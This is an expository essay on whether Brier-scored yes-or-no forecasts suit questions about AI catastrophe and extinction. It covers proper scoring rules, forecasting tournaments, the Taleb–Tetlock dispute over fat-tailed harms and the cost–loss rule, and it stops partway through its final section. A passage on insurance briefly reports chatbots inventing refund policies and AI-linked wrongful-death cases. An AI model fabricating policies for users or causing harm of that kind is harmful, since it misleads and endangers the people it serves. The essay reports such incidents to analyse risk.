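# Whether binary forecasting accuracy is the right target for AI catastrophe questions

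## Yes-or-no forecasts and the questions asked about AI catastrophe

A binary forecast is a probability given for a yes-or-no question, for example a 30% chance that a certain government will fall before the end of the year. Forecasting platforms and tournaments judge forecasters by their accuracy, meaning how close their probabilities came to what happened. In recent years researchers have asked for binary forecasts of the worst things artificial intelligence might do, including killing a tenth of humanity and causing human extinction. The probabilities forecasters give are mostly small, but the harms are enormous, and nobody may be around to check the answers to the extinction questions. Forecasting researchers and specialists in extreme risk disagree about whether accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the right target in such cases, in good part because they want accuracy for different purposes.

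### How a binary forecast gets its score

Resolution is the official recording of a question's answer, after which organisers can score the forecasts. Question writers set out in advance what will count as a yes and by what date. "Will either country recall its ambassador before 1 July?" is easier to resolve than "Will relations between the two countries get worse?", which leaves too much to argue about. Resolution can take a long time. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had 172 questions, and only 38 had known outcomes when the organisers looked back in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that runs forecasting studies.

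The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a ceasefire lasting through June, 30% to a central bank cutting interest rates in July, and 60% to a bill passing by August. The ceasefire lasts, the bank keeps rates unchanged, and the bill fails. The squared differences are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, and their average is about 0.15. Someone who answered 50% to every question would get 0.25. A forecaster who rounded the three probabilities to 100%, 0% and 100% would score 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.33.

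The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) was trying to stop forecasters at the US Weather Bureau from gaming the formula used to grade them. A forecaster who knew the formula could announce "something other than what he thinks will occur" because it was likely to score better, so Brier wanted a formula that gave forecasters no reason to do this.

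Statisticians now call such a formula a proper scoring rule: a forecaster's best expected score comes from reporting what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call the rule strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation. Two lines of algebra show that the Brier score passes. Let *q* be the probability the forecaster believes and *p* the one they report. They expect a penalty of (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and of *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected score is

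*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term depends only on the belief, so the forecaster can't change it. The squared term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best only by reporting the belief honestly. Scoring by the plain gap between probability and outcome, without squaring, would reward exaggeration, though that rule looks just as reasonable. A forecaster whose belief is 70% has an expected gap of 0.42 when reporting 70% but only 0.30 when reporting 100%.

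The Brier score is one of several proper scoring rules. Another is the log score, a penalty that grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Waghmare and Ziegel note that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, while the platform Metaculus uses the log score.

Calibration is a separate virtue, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 10% chance happen one time in ten. To measure calibration, an analyst groups forecasts with roughly the same probability and counts how often the event followed. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts and found that the forecasters were overconfident when they gave high probabilities. When they gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

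*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency of an event can be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone anything about the case at hand. In Brier's own worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. The actual forecaster, who told wet days from dry ones with some skill, scored 0.095, and lower scores are better. (Brier's published figures are twice these because he added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately.) The Brier score splits exactly into a calibration part and a part called refinement, which reflects how well the forecaster sorts likely cases from unlikely ones. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) traces this result back to the 1960s.

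### The intelligence tournaments

Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right. The idea of holding political forecasters to the same standard owes most to tournaments that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead the winning team. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers describe the tournaments' aim as improving intelligence analysts' probability estimates on geopolitical questions that would resolve soon enough to give forecasters rapid feedback.

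The agency wanted to measure differences in skill, so it avoided questions on which nobody could do better than chance, such as whether the stock market will rise tomorrow. It also avoided questions that everybody would get right. Tetlock and colleagues' example is whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow. Experts screened the questions in advance for events they thought were between 10% and 90% likely. Topics included the collapse of the Assad regime in 2013, the gap between German and Spanish bond yields, and casualties in naval clashes in the South China Sea. Over four years and more than 400 such questions, the winning programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

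Part of that success came from finding unusually good forecasters. A superforecaster is a generalist chosen for an excellent record on short-run questions. Most earned the label in the original tournaments, and Good Judgment Inc. has since added top performers from its public site. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), superforecasters' advantage persisted over several years of geopolitical forecasting, which is hard to attribute to luck. But this is evidence only about questions with middling probabilities and answers due soon.

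### Turning AI catastrophe into a question

Public discussion of AI risk mostly lacks questions precise enough to resolve. Researchers quote figures for "p(doom)", their probability that AI causes some catastrophe, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. Three of the figures in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) show the difficulty. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Only Hubinger's figure specifies both a definite event and a deadline, but "over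 10%" is a lower bound, and scoring a forecast requires a specific probability.

Loose wording causes trouble in formal surveys too. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% among 59 respondents, a group the organisers describe as self-selected for concern, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The respondents disagreed partly about AI and partly about what the question meant, so no adjudicator could grade their answers against one another. One put extinction itself below 10% and most of the risk in disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another did not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence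 on it.

Tournament organisers avoid the problem by counting people. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, which is over 800 million people at today's population. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000, so the question would resolve yes even if 4,000 people survived. The question also has to tie the deaths to AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked whether the population would fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100 "with AI being a proximate cause". The Metaculus user lbiii (2024) put much the same question to the public in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, which is scheduled to resolve in July 2100.

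The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent estimates, from a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The survey kept the 10% threshold and counted deaths among people alive at the start of a five-year period. Respondents gave separate answers under different assumptions about the pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table lists the experts' medians alongside other figures, including those that Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives for the 2022 tournament.

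| Who answered | Event, by 2100 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe (over 10% of humans die within five years) | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI extinction (population below 5,000) | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| Metaculus users, on a question opened in August 2024 | AI extinction | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe | 2% |
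| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe | 10% |

These numbers depend heavily on the threshold. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. For the much larger 10% catastrophe by the same year, the medians were 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress.

Counting people still leaves some ambiguity. If terrorists release a pathogen they designed with an AI system's help, somebody must decide whether AI was a proximate cause. In their written explanations, some members of the 2026 panel argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others thought the routes without AI were still substantial. The thresholds also omit part of the usual definition of existential risk, which *Extinction of the human species*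 takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That definition covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as its extinction. If AI were used to run a permanent tyranny and eight billion people went on living under it, every question in the table would still count that as a no.

The small numbers themselves deserve some suspicion. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament's results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge limits on what skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented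 events.

### What accuracy is for

People use forecasting accuracy to reward honest reports, identify good forecasters, and guide decisions. In a tournament about bond yields and naval skirmishes, it serves all three purposes well enough that nobody needs to separate them, but on questions about AI catastrophe it can serve one without serving the others.

A proper scoring rule encourages honest reporting if forecasters care about their expected score and expect to receive it. Someone who only wants to finish first among several hundred entrants may do better by gambling on extreme answers. Most forecasters will be dead before a question about 2100 resolves, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to receive a score. The 2022 organisers accepted this problem. Hadshar explains that, for questions about years after 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants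 would say.

Identifying good forecasters takes a record of many questions. A person who said 10% and saw the event happen may have been wrong or unlucky. Luck evens out over many questions, but a fair comparison requires forecasters to have answered the same ones, because the term *q*(1 − *q*) in the algebra gives even the best-informed forecaster a higher expected penalty on some questions than on others. The choice of scoring rule also matters. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that every proper rule puts a perfect forecaster first in the long run, but different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. *Proper Calibeating* traces part of this disagreement to refinement. As calibration error shrinks under the Brier score, it also shrinks under every proper rule with bounded penalties, but refinement can improve under one rule without improving under another.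 All the forecasters in the table are imperfect, so which of them is "most accurate" depends partly on which mistakes the scorer has chosen to penalize.

Binary forecasting accuracy is least suited to guiding decisions. Brier opened the 1950 paper with the old complaint that the forecasts a scoring system ranks best "may not be the most useful forecasts". An average Brier score gives a question about bond yields the same weight as a question about a war. Tetlock and colleagues reply that analysts should supply accurate probabilities, while policymakers, whose job is to make value judgments, should decide how high a probability must be before they raise an alarm. They illustrate this with hypothetical curves for a superforecaster and an ordinary forecaster. A policymaker who wants to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms on 50% of the harmless cases when relying on the superforecaster,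 and on 67% when relying on the ordinary one. To catch 99%, the false alarms rise to 90% and 96%. Better forecasting helps in both cases, but it helps much less when the policymaker must catch nearly every threat, as is roughly the case for anyone guarding against extinction.

They also ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether the briefers' track records would have made the president more likely to act. This example is a fair defence of accuracy as a guide to action, but it assumes the president already knows roughly how bad a pandemic would be.

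Binary forecasts can be scored to reward honesty and identify good forecasters, and they can be used to guide decisions. The objections to binary accuracy affect these uses differently. In 2022 the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade", arguing that tournaments cannot measure the chance of extreme losses. If harm from AI is fat-tailed, so that a few rare and huge outcomes dominate the average, a decision maker may need much more than the probability of crossing one threshold, but under a proper scoring rule honest forecasts still score best on average. Tetlock and colleagues replied that their programme never set out to assess the tails, which defends the tournaments but doesn't settle what should guide decisions about AI. Forecasts on a question that never resolves cannot be scored, so they can neither reward honesty nor help identify good forecasters,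 though a government could still act on them if it had some other reason to trust them. Doubts about whether a record in geopolitics carries over to AI are about whom to believe. So, for the most part, is the worry about tiny probabilities, since two people whose estimates of a remote event differ tenfold will almost always finish with nearly the same Brier score.

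## Why a good probability can misstate expected harm

The question "Will AI kill more than a tenth of humanity?" resolves yes whether 900 million people die or 5 billion. The difference doesn't affect anyone's Brier score, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, makes a general argument about this difference between forecasts and consequences. He introduces it with a story about a trader who tells a manager that the market will go up. The manager is angry to discover that the trader has bet on a fall, but the answer and the bet are consistent. The market will probably rise a little, but if it falls it may fall a long way, so betting on a fall pays better on average.

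### The chance of a disaster and its expected cost

Let *X* be the number of people an AI accident kills, and let *K* be a threshold, say one million deaths. The exceedance probability, P(*X* > *K*), is the chance that deaths exceed the threshold, and this is what a binary forecast estimates. The expected harm above the threshold is the sum of all death tolls larger than *K*, each weighted by its probability:

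*H* = ∫ *x f*(*x*) d*x*, from *K* to infinity,

where *f* is the probability density of *X*. It is tempting to estimate *H* as *K* × P(*X* > *K*), the threshold times the chance of passing it. Taleb thinks economists, psychologists and risk managers make this substitution far too often. It always gives too low a figure, because it counts every disaster as if it had only just crossed the threshold. Dividing *H* by the shortcut shows how far off it is:

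*H* / (*K* × P(*X* > *K*)) = (average harm of the events that exceed *K*) / *K*.

For a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal bell curve, this ratio tends to 1 as the threshold rises. Huge values are so much rarer than large ones that nearly all values above a high threshold are only just above it, so the shortcut causes little error.

Under a fat tail, where rare, huge values dominate the average, the ratio stays above 1. In the standard case, the exceedance probability for large *x* follows a power law, P(*X* > *x*) ≈ *Cx*^(−α). The number α is the tail index, and the smaller it is, the fatter the tail. The density is then about α*Cx*^(−α−1), and if α is greater than 1 the integral gives

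*H* = α*CK*^(1−α) / (α − 1).

The shortcut gives *K* × *CK*^(−α) = *CK*^(1−α), so the ratio is α/(α − 1).

The threshold cancels out, so raising it doesn't make the shortcut more accurate. If α is 1.1, accidents that kill more than a thousand people kill 11,000 on average, and those that kill more than a million kill 11 million. Taleb concludes that under fat tails there is no typical "collapse" or "disaster" that a yes-or-no question could refer to. A bet on whether one happens is like health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

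Taleb's figures for the two kinds of distribution show the contrast.

| Exceedance probability | Ratio, normal distribution | Ratio, fat tail with α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.36 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.14 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.08 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.06 | 11 |

The best-known fat-tailed distribution is the "80/20" one, named for the economist Vilfredo Pareto's finding that a fifth of Italians owned four-fifths of the land. Its tail index, α, is about 1.16, which gives a ratio a little above 7. As α falls towards 1, the ratio grows without limit.

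Taleb also expresses the ratio as a corrected probability, the one that would make the shortcut give the right answer. With α at 1.1, a probability of 1% becomes 11%, and a probability of 10% becomes 110%. Taleb uses this to question a well-known claim in psychology that people overestimate rare dangers. Someone who gives too high a figure for floods or botulism may be including the severity of the event rather than misjudging its probability. But severity still needs a separate number, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

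### Two forecasters with the same score

Suppose two forecasters each give a 1% chance that an AI accident will kill more than a million people by some date. One believes that deaths above that level follow a power law with α = 1.1, and the other believes α = 2. Both get a Brier score of 0.0001 if no such accident happens and 0.9801 if one does. Their scores would stay equal over any number of questions with this threshold, as long as they kept giving the same probabilities.

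The first forecaster expects an accident of this kind to kill 11 million people on average, and the second expects 2 million. Multiplying these averages by the 1% probability gives 110,000 expected deaths for the first forecaster and 20,000 for the second, while the shortcut gives 10,000 for both. These figures ignore the limit set by the world's population. The second forecaster would need a probability of 5.5% to expect as many deaths as the first. A forecaster who said 3% and believed α = 2 would sound more alarmed than the first forecaster but expect 60,000 deaths, just over half as many.

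Existing surveys leave expected harm largely uncertain. MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked experts to spread 100 points over five levels of severity for each of 24 AI risks. The top level ranges from a million deaths, or $100 billion of damage, to an existential threat to humanity. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, which is roughly that top level. If the harm were deaths, a 10% chance could mean anywhere from 100,000 to about 800 million expected deaths.

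A good record on binary questions can't make up for missing information about severity. The squared gap in a Brier score never exceeds 1, so one surprise has a limited effect on the average score, which stabilizes fairly quickly. When harm has a fat tail, a single event can outweigh all earlier events combined. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, calculate that an average drawn from an 80/20 distribution needs about 10^14 observations to become as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. Taleb uses Morgan Stanley as an example of a correct forecast with a ruinous outcome. In 2007 the bank took positions that would profit from a moderate fall in house prices but lose heavily in a severe one. Prices fell as it had predicted, but so severely that it lost $10 billion.

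The probability still matters because expected harm is the exceedance probability multiplied by the average harm of the events that exceed the threshold. If a forecaster gives 1% when the right figure is 2%, the estimate of expected harm will be half what it should be, whatever the tail index. Taleb's stronger conclusion, that in risk management "one should never operate in probability space", follows from the ratio only if errors about severity are so large that reducing errors about probability helps little. In the example above, disagreement about the tail changes expected deaths by a factor of 5.5. Forecasters' disagreements about probability are about as large. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of nearly six on the probability of AI catastrophe and nearly eight on extinction.

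### How more uncertainty can lower the probability

Probability and expected harm can move in opposite directions. Taleb shows this with the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. Its tail is thinner than a power law's but much fatter than the bell curve's. Suppose AI accidents kill 1,000 people a year on average, and a forecaster keeps that average fixed while becoming less sure how the deaths are spread across years. This raises σ, the parameter that measures the spread. As σ rises, the chance of a year with more than 1,000 deaths falls, because it equals Φ(−σ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected deaths from such years rise, because they equal 1,000 × Φ(σ/2).

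| Spread (σ) | Chance of more than 1,000 deaths in a year | Expected deaths from such years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 599 |
| 1 | 31% | 691 |
| 2 | 16% | 841 |
| 4 | 2% | 977 |

As σ grows, most years become quieter and a few become terrible. Someone tracking only the probability would conclude that the danger had nearly disappeared. Taleb compares this to venture capital, where the riskier project is less likely to succeed but pays more if it does.

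The result depends on where the threshold is. With the same average but a threshold of 10,000 deaths, raising σ from 1 to 2 raises the probability from about 0.25% to 1.6%, and expected deaths from years above the threshold rise from 36 to 440. The two move in opposite directions only when σ grows further. At σ = 4, the probability has fallen back to 0.5%, while expected deaths have reached 923. Forecasting questions about AI catastrophe have thresholds far above any plausible yearly average, so greater uncertainty should often raise both the probability and the expected harm, though expected harm may rise much faster.

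### Growth that compounds

Fat tails have a common source in processes that multiply. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo give the simplest case, a quantity that grows exponentially at an uncertain rate. Let the total growth be *r*, so that the final size is *X* = *e*^*r*, and suppose *r* follows an exponential distribution, a thin-tailed one with P(*r* > *s*) = *e*^(−λ*s*). Then

P(*X* > *x*) = P(*r* > ln *x*) = *e*^(−λ ln *x*) = *x*^(−λ).

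This is a power law with tail index λ. Exponentiation turns modest differences in the growth rate into enormous differences in size. More variable growth makes λ smaller and the tail fatter. When the three simulated a million cases with λ = ½, the histogram of growth rates looked ordinary, but a single huge value dominated the sizes.

In a contagion, one infected person infects others, who infect more, whereas one car crash doesn't cause the next. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied deaths from major pandemics over about 2,500 years and found an extremely fat tail, with an estimated tail index below 1. To check how much this estimate depends on particular events, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo drew nine random samples of 30 from the 72 pandemics, and it stayed much the same.

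If the index is 1 or less, the integral for *H* has no finite value, so there is no average harm to estimate, and a sample average never settles however many observations go into it. Taleb and colleagues call such variables "simply not forecastable". They add that even with an index as high as 2.5, the average is too unstable to forecast in practice. An index of 1 or less therefore rules out the shortcut, and it also rules out expected harm as a target unless losses are capped.

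### The exchange between Taleb and Tetlock

Well before their quarrel, Taleb and Philip Tetlock co-wrote *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), which separates yes-or-no "binaries" from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoffs can take many values. The paper argues that most real-world exposures are vanilla, that binaries capture them poorly, and that decision makers confuse the two because people tend to answer an easier question than the one in front of them. Its opening, which appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, uses the First World War as an example. A few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill twenty million people and prepare the way for one that killed sixty million more.

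The dispute began during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a paper that came out in print in 2022, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo were mainly answering the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had warned against drastic decisions based on unreliable data. They argued that a single predicted death toll would describe a fat-tailed process poorly even if it came true. They accepted that the probability of exceeding a threshold can be forecast, and that the Brier score suits such forecasts. They thought this was exactly why forecasters are drawn to these probabilities, which they called "essentially useless for risk management purposes". They pointed out that insurers rely on expected shortfall, the average loss once losses have passed some threshold.

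In a footnote on Tetlock's work, they called it wrong to assess tails through "sports-like 'tournaments'" when extreme value theory was available. This branch of statistics estimates the shape of a tail from the largest events on record. Taleb (2020) had already called superforecasting a "masquerade" in a short statement that June. But the three also acknowledged that some warnings are frivolous, and limited their case for precaution to systemic risks that multiply.

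Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournaments had a different goal, and that dismissing them was like dismissing a 30% improvement in human eyesight because people still couldn't see predators miles away. They proposed signal detection theory, which comes from the study of how observers pick out a faint signal from noise, as common ground. In this theory, every potential threat produces some evidence. Real threats tend to produce more than harmless cases, but the bell curves for the two groups overlap. A more skilled analyst separates the curves better. Wherever a policymaker sets the threshold for an alarm, some real threats will fall below it and some harmless cases above it.

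In their illustration, Tetlock and colleagues placed the two curves one standard deviation apart for a superforecaster and half a standard deviation apart for an ordinary forecaster. The first three columns below give their rates. The last two show what those rates would mean if only one case in a thousand were a real threat.

| Real threats caught | False-alarm rate, superforecaster | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecaster | False alarms per threat caught, superforecaster | False alarms per threat caught, ordinary forecaster |
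|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% | 320 | 619 |
| 84% | 50% | 67% | 595 | 797 |
| 99% | 90% | 96% | 908 | 969 |

On this picture, superforecasting improves the trade-off and under Taleb's programme policymakers would accept more false alarms, so the two are complementary. Better forecasting nearly halves the false alarms for someone content to catch half the threats, but removes only about one in sixteen for someone who insists on catching 99%. Both figures assume that forecasters are just as skilled when threats are rare. The curves describe questions like those in the tournaments, and Tetlock and colleagues admit there are good statistical reasons to expect their methods' benefit to shrink towards zero as events get rarer.

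The signal-detection approach also has the flaw Taleb criticised in 2020. It doesn't weight threats by severity, so missing an accident that would kill a hundred people counts the same as missing one that would kill a hundred million. Tetlock and colleagues partly recognise the problem. They describe the usual measure of skill, the area under the curve, as unstable and eventually meaningless in fat-tailed domains, though they hope statisticians can develop sturdier measures. They also accept that assessing the tail risk of, say, a war between China and the United States would require forecasts of whole distributions and different scoring rules.

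Tetlock and colleagues' strongest point against Taleb is that if society should act on some warnings of systemic disaster and ignore others, somebody has to judge which are too improbable to act on. They mention genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider as technologies that a sufficiently vivid worst case could have stopped. Knowing that a process multiplies doesn't tell us how likely it is to start. They conclude that Taleb's side also relies on probability judgments, but leaves them unstated and therefore untested.

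Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, rejected the offer of peace. They denied that the 2013 paper had called the two approaches complementary and said it had claimed the opposite. They also rejected the language of false positives as useful in medicine but not in insurance, where decisions depend on the whole distribution of losses. Their mathematical case starts from an identity:

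*H* = *K* × P(*X* > *K*) + ∫ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*, with the integral from *K* to infinity.

The shortcut gives the first part and omits the second. For the forecaster who believed α = 1.1, the two parts are 10,000 and 100,000 expected deaths. For the one who believed α = 2, they are 10,000 each. However, the omitted part consists entirely of exceedance probabilities at higher thresholds, so accurate binary forecasts at enough thresholds would recover most of the expected harm. Taleb's 2020 paper anticipated this argument and objected that an exact match would take an infinite series of bets, which would turn a prediction market into a financial market. But a policymaker can use an approximation, and forecasts at even three or four thresholds would have shown the difference between the two forecasters.

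The rejoinder's new result is that a small error in probability can go with an unbounded error in the size of harm. Under a power law, the loss exceeded with probability *p* is *K* = *Lp*^(−1/α), where *L* is a constant. Suppose a forecaster puts an event at one in 1,000 when the right figure is one in 10,000. The probability is off by only 0.0009, but the one-in-10,000 loss is about three times the one-in-1,000 loss if α is 2, eight times if α is 1.1, and a hundred times if α is ½. Taleb and colleagues then treat the probability itself as uncertain, and show that for small enough α the expected size of the loss is infinite.

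This is correct when the question is how bad the one-in-10,000 disaster is, as it is for anyone setting the height of a sea wall. Tournament forecasters instead estimate the probability of crossing a fixed threshold, so an error in that probability changes the estimate of expected harm only in proportion. The infinite result also requires the true probability to have some chance of being arbitrarily close to zero. If a forecaster could be confident that it lay between 0.5% and 2%, the corresponding disaster sizes would differ by a factor of only about 3.5 when α is 1.1.

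Taleb and colleagues ended by asking for evidence that refining the estimate of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference "in any practical situation". They suggested that forecasters test themselves on sports and elections, where binary probabilities do apply and a good forecaster can make money. Tetlock's side has hypothetical cases of better decisions, such as the warning of a pandemic in 2020, but its tournaments measured accuracy, not how anyone used the forecasts. Taleb's side never explained how to dismiss a frivolous warning without some estimate of its probability. The rejoinder says that earlier papers had already covered most of Tetlock's points, but those papers only restrict the case for precaution to multiplying, systemic risks, without specifying how likely such a risk must be before anyone should act on it.

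### Whether harm from AI has a fat tail

Both sides argued mainly about pandemics, wars and financial markets. Researchers can analyse many centuries of pandemic deaths, but AI has no comparable record. How far Taleb's ratio applies to AI therefore depends on a premise that neither side examined.

The clearest attempt to derive a fat tail for AI is Perrier (2025), *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. The model has a control parameter, which might stand for computing power or the strength of an attack on a system's safeguards. Below a critical value the system stays safe and the loss is zero, while above it the system jumps to a different state and the loss can be very large. Perrier gives conditions under which losses follow something like a power law. In one version, damage grows without limit as the parameter approaches the critical value from above, which easily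 produces a power law. In the paper's working example, though, the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value. Very large losses then require the parameter to go far past that value, so the shape of the tail depends on how often this happens. Perrier notes that the parameter could have either an exponential or a power-law tail, and there is little data to choose between them. The power law for losses in this example therefore comes from assuming a power law for the parameter.

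*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on combining scenarios with numerical risk models, treats catastrophes as events that occur at random, each causing a loss drawn from the same distribution. It offers the exponential distribution as a simple case, without claiming that real AI losses follow it. The exponential distribution has a thin tail, and losses that pass a threshold exceed it by the same average amount however high the threshold is, so the shortcut works well for large losses. The paper also says that analysts need to specify a loss distribution before they can calculate anything, and that they cannot anticipate every route to extreme harm.

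Extreme losses are a practical concern for insurers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see "signs of thickening tails" in the risks from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. The worst known incidents have become more serious, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Trout and colleagues also describe a catastrophe in which $100 billion in direct damage sets off a slowdown that reduces economic output by several trillion dollars. Insurers make the slowdown worse by suddenly withdrawing cover. These are plausible mechanisms for a fat tail. The increase in the severity of the worst incidents is weak evidence of one, however, because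 the number of AI systems in use has also risen, and the largest value in a growing sample tends to increase whatever the distribution.

Incident records can't yet show whether AI harms follow a power law. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed an MIT repository of AI incidents using versions of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. They found the strongest concentration in environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. But the data mostly put severity in ordered categories such as "severe", which don't show how much worse one case was than another. Concentration alone also wouldn't identify a power law. A power law with an 80/20 split has a Gini index of about 0.76, while a lognormal with σ = 2 has a higher index, 0.84, despite its thinner extreme tail.

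A better argument for the premise is that AI might do harm by several routes, and the route with the fattest tail accounts for most of the largest losses, even if it rarely causes an accident. If those routes include an engineered pandemic and a war, AI harm would inherit much of their tails, so the argument doesn't require AI to have a tail of its own. Taleb and colleagues put the tail index for both pandemics and wars below 1. The weak point is that a pathogen designed with AI might not spread like the natural ones in the historical record, and could be easier or harder to contain.

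Taken literally, forecasters' own answers also suggest a very fat tail. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the experts' median probabilities for 2050 were 62% for the smaller AI disaster (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) and 5% for the death of a tenth of humanity under rapid progress. The second death toll is about 16 million times the first, but its probability is only about 12 times smaller. A single power law through both points would have a tail index of about 0.15, or about 0.25 using the 1% that experts gave under slow progress. These figures are rough because the smaller disaster can qualify on damage alone and its probability doesn't assume a particular pace of progress. They are also so low that a single power law is probably the wrong description. Many respondents may see a global AI catastrophe as a separate kind of event, such as a loss of control, rather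 than a very large version of an ordinary accident.

Some of the panel's forecasters thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. That would make the tail thinner by interrupting the compounding that produces fat tails, but only if the early disasters were small enough to survive and came in time for governments to act.

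## When a probability is enough to act on, and whether extinction is such a case

A probability misstates expected harm only when the harm can vary. If a disaster always does the same amount of harm, its expected harm is proportional to its probability, and forecasting the whole distribution would add nothing. Taleb accepts that multiplying the threshold by the probability gives the exact expected harm in this case, and he gives a single patient's survival as an example of a truly binary outcome. Human extinction looks like the same kind of outcome on a larger scale.

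### The cost–loss rule

Meteorologists have used a simple model of acting on a probability since the 1960s, and Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, sets it out in full. Someone can pay a cost *C* for protection against an event that has probability *p*. If the event happens and they haven't paid, they lose a fixed amount *L*. Protection costs *C* whatever happens, while going without costs *pL* on average, so protection is the cheaper choice when

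*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

Palmer and Richardson write in *Decisions, decisions…!* that if precautions cost a tenth of the loss they prevent, a forecast user should take them whenever the probability of that loss exceeds 10%. Users know their own costs and losses, so they need only the probability from the forecaster, and two users with very different thresholds can rely on the same forecast.

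The threshold for acting can be far below 1%. Suppose the operator of a data centre can spend $200,000 on a backup cooling system that would prevent a failure costing $100 million. The system is worth buying if the probability of failure is above 0.2%. At 0.4%, the expected loss is $400,000, so buying the system saves $200,000 on average. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $100,000, so buying it loses $100,000 on average. The difference between forecasts of 0.1% and 0.4% therefore changes the decision, while the tenfold difference between 0.4% and 4% does not.

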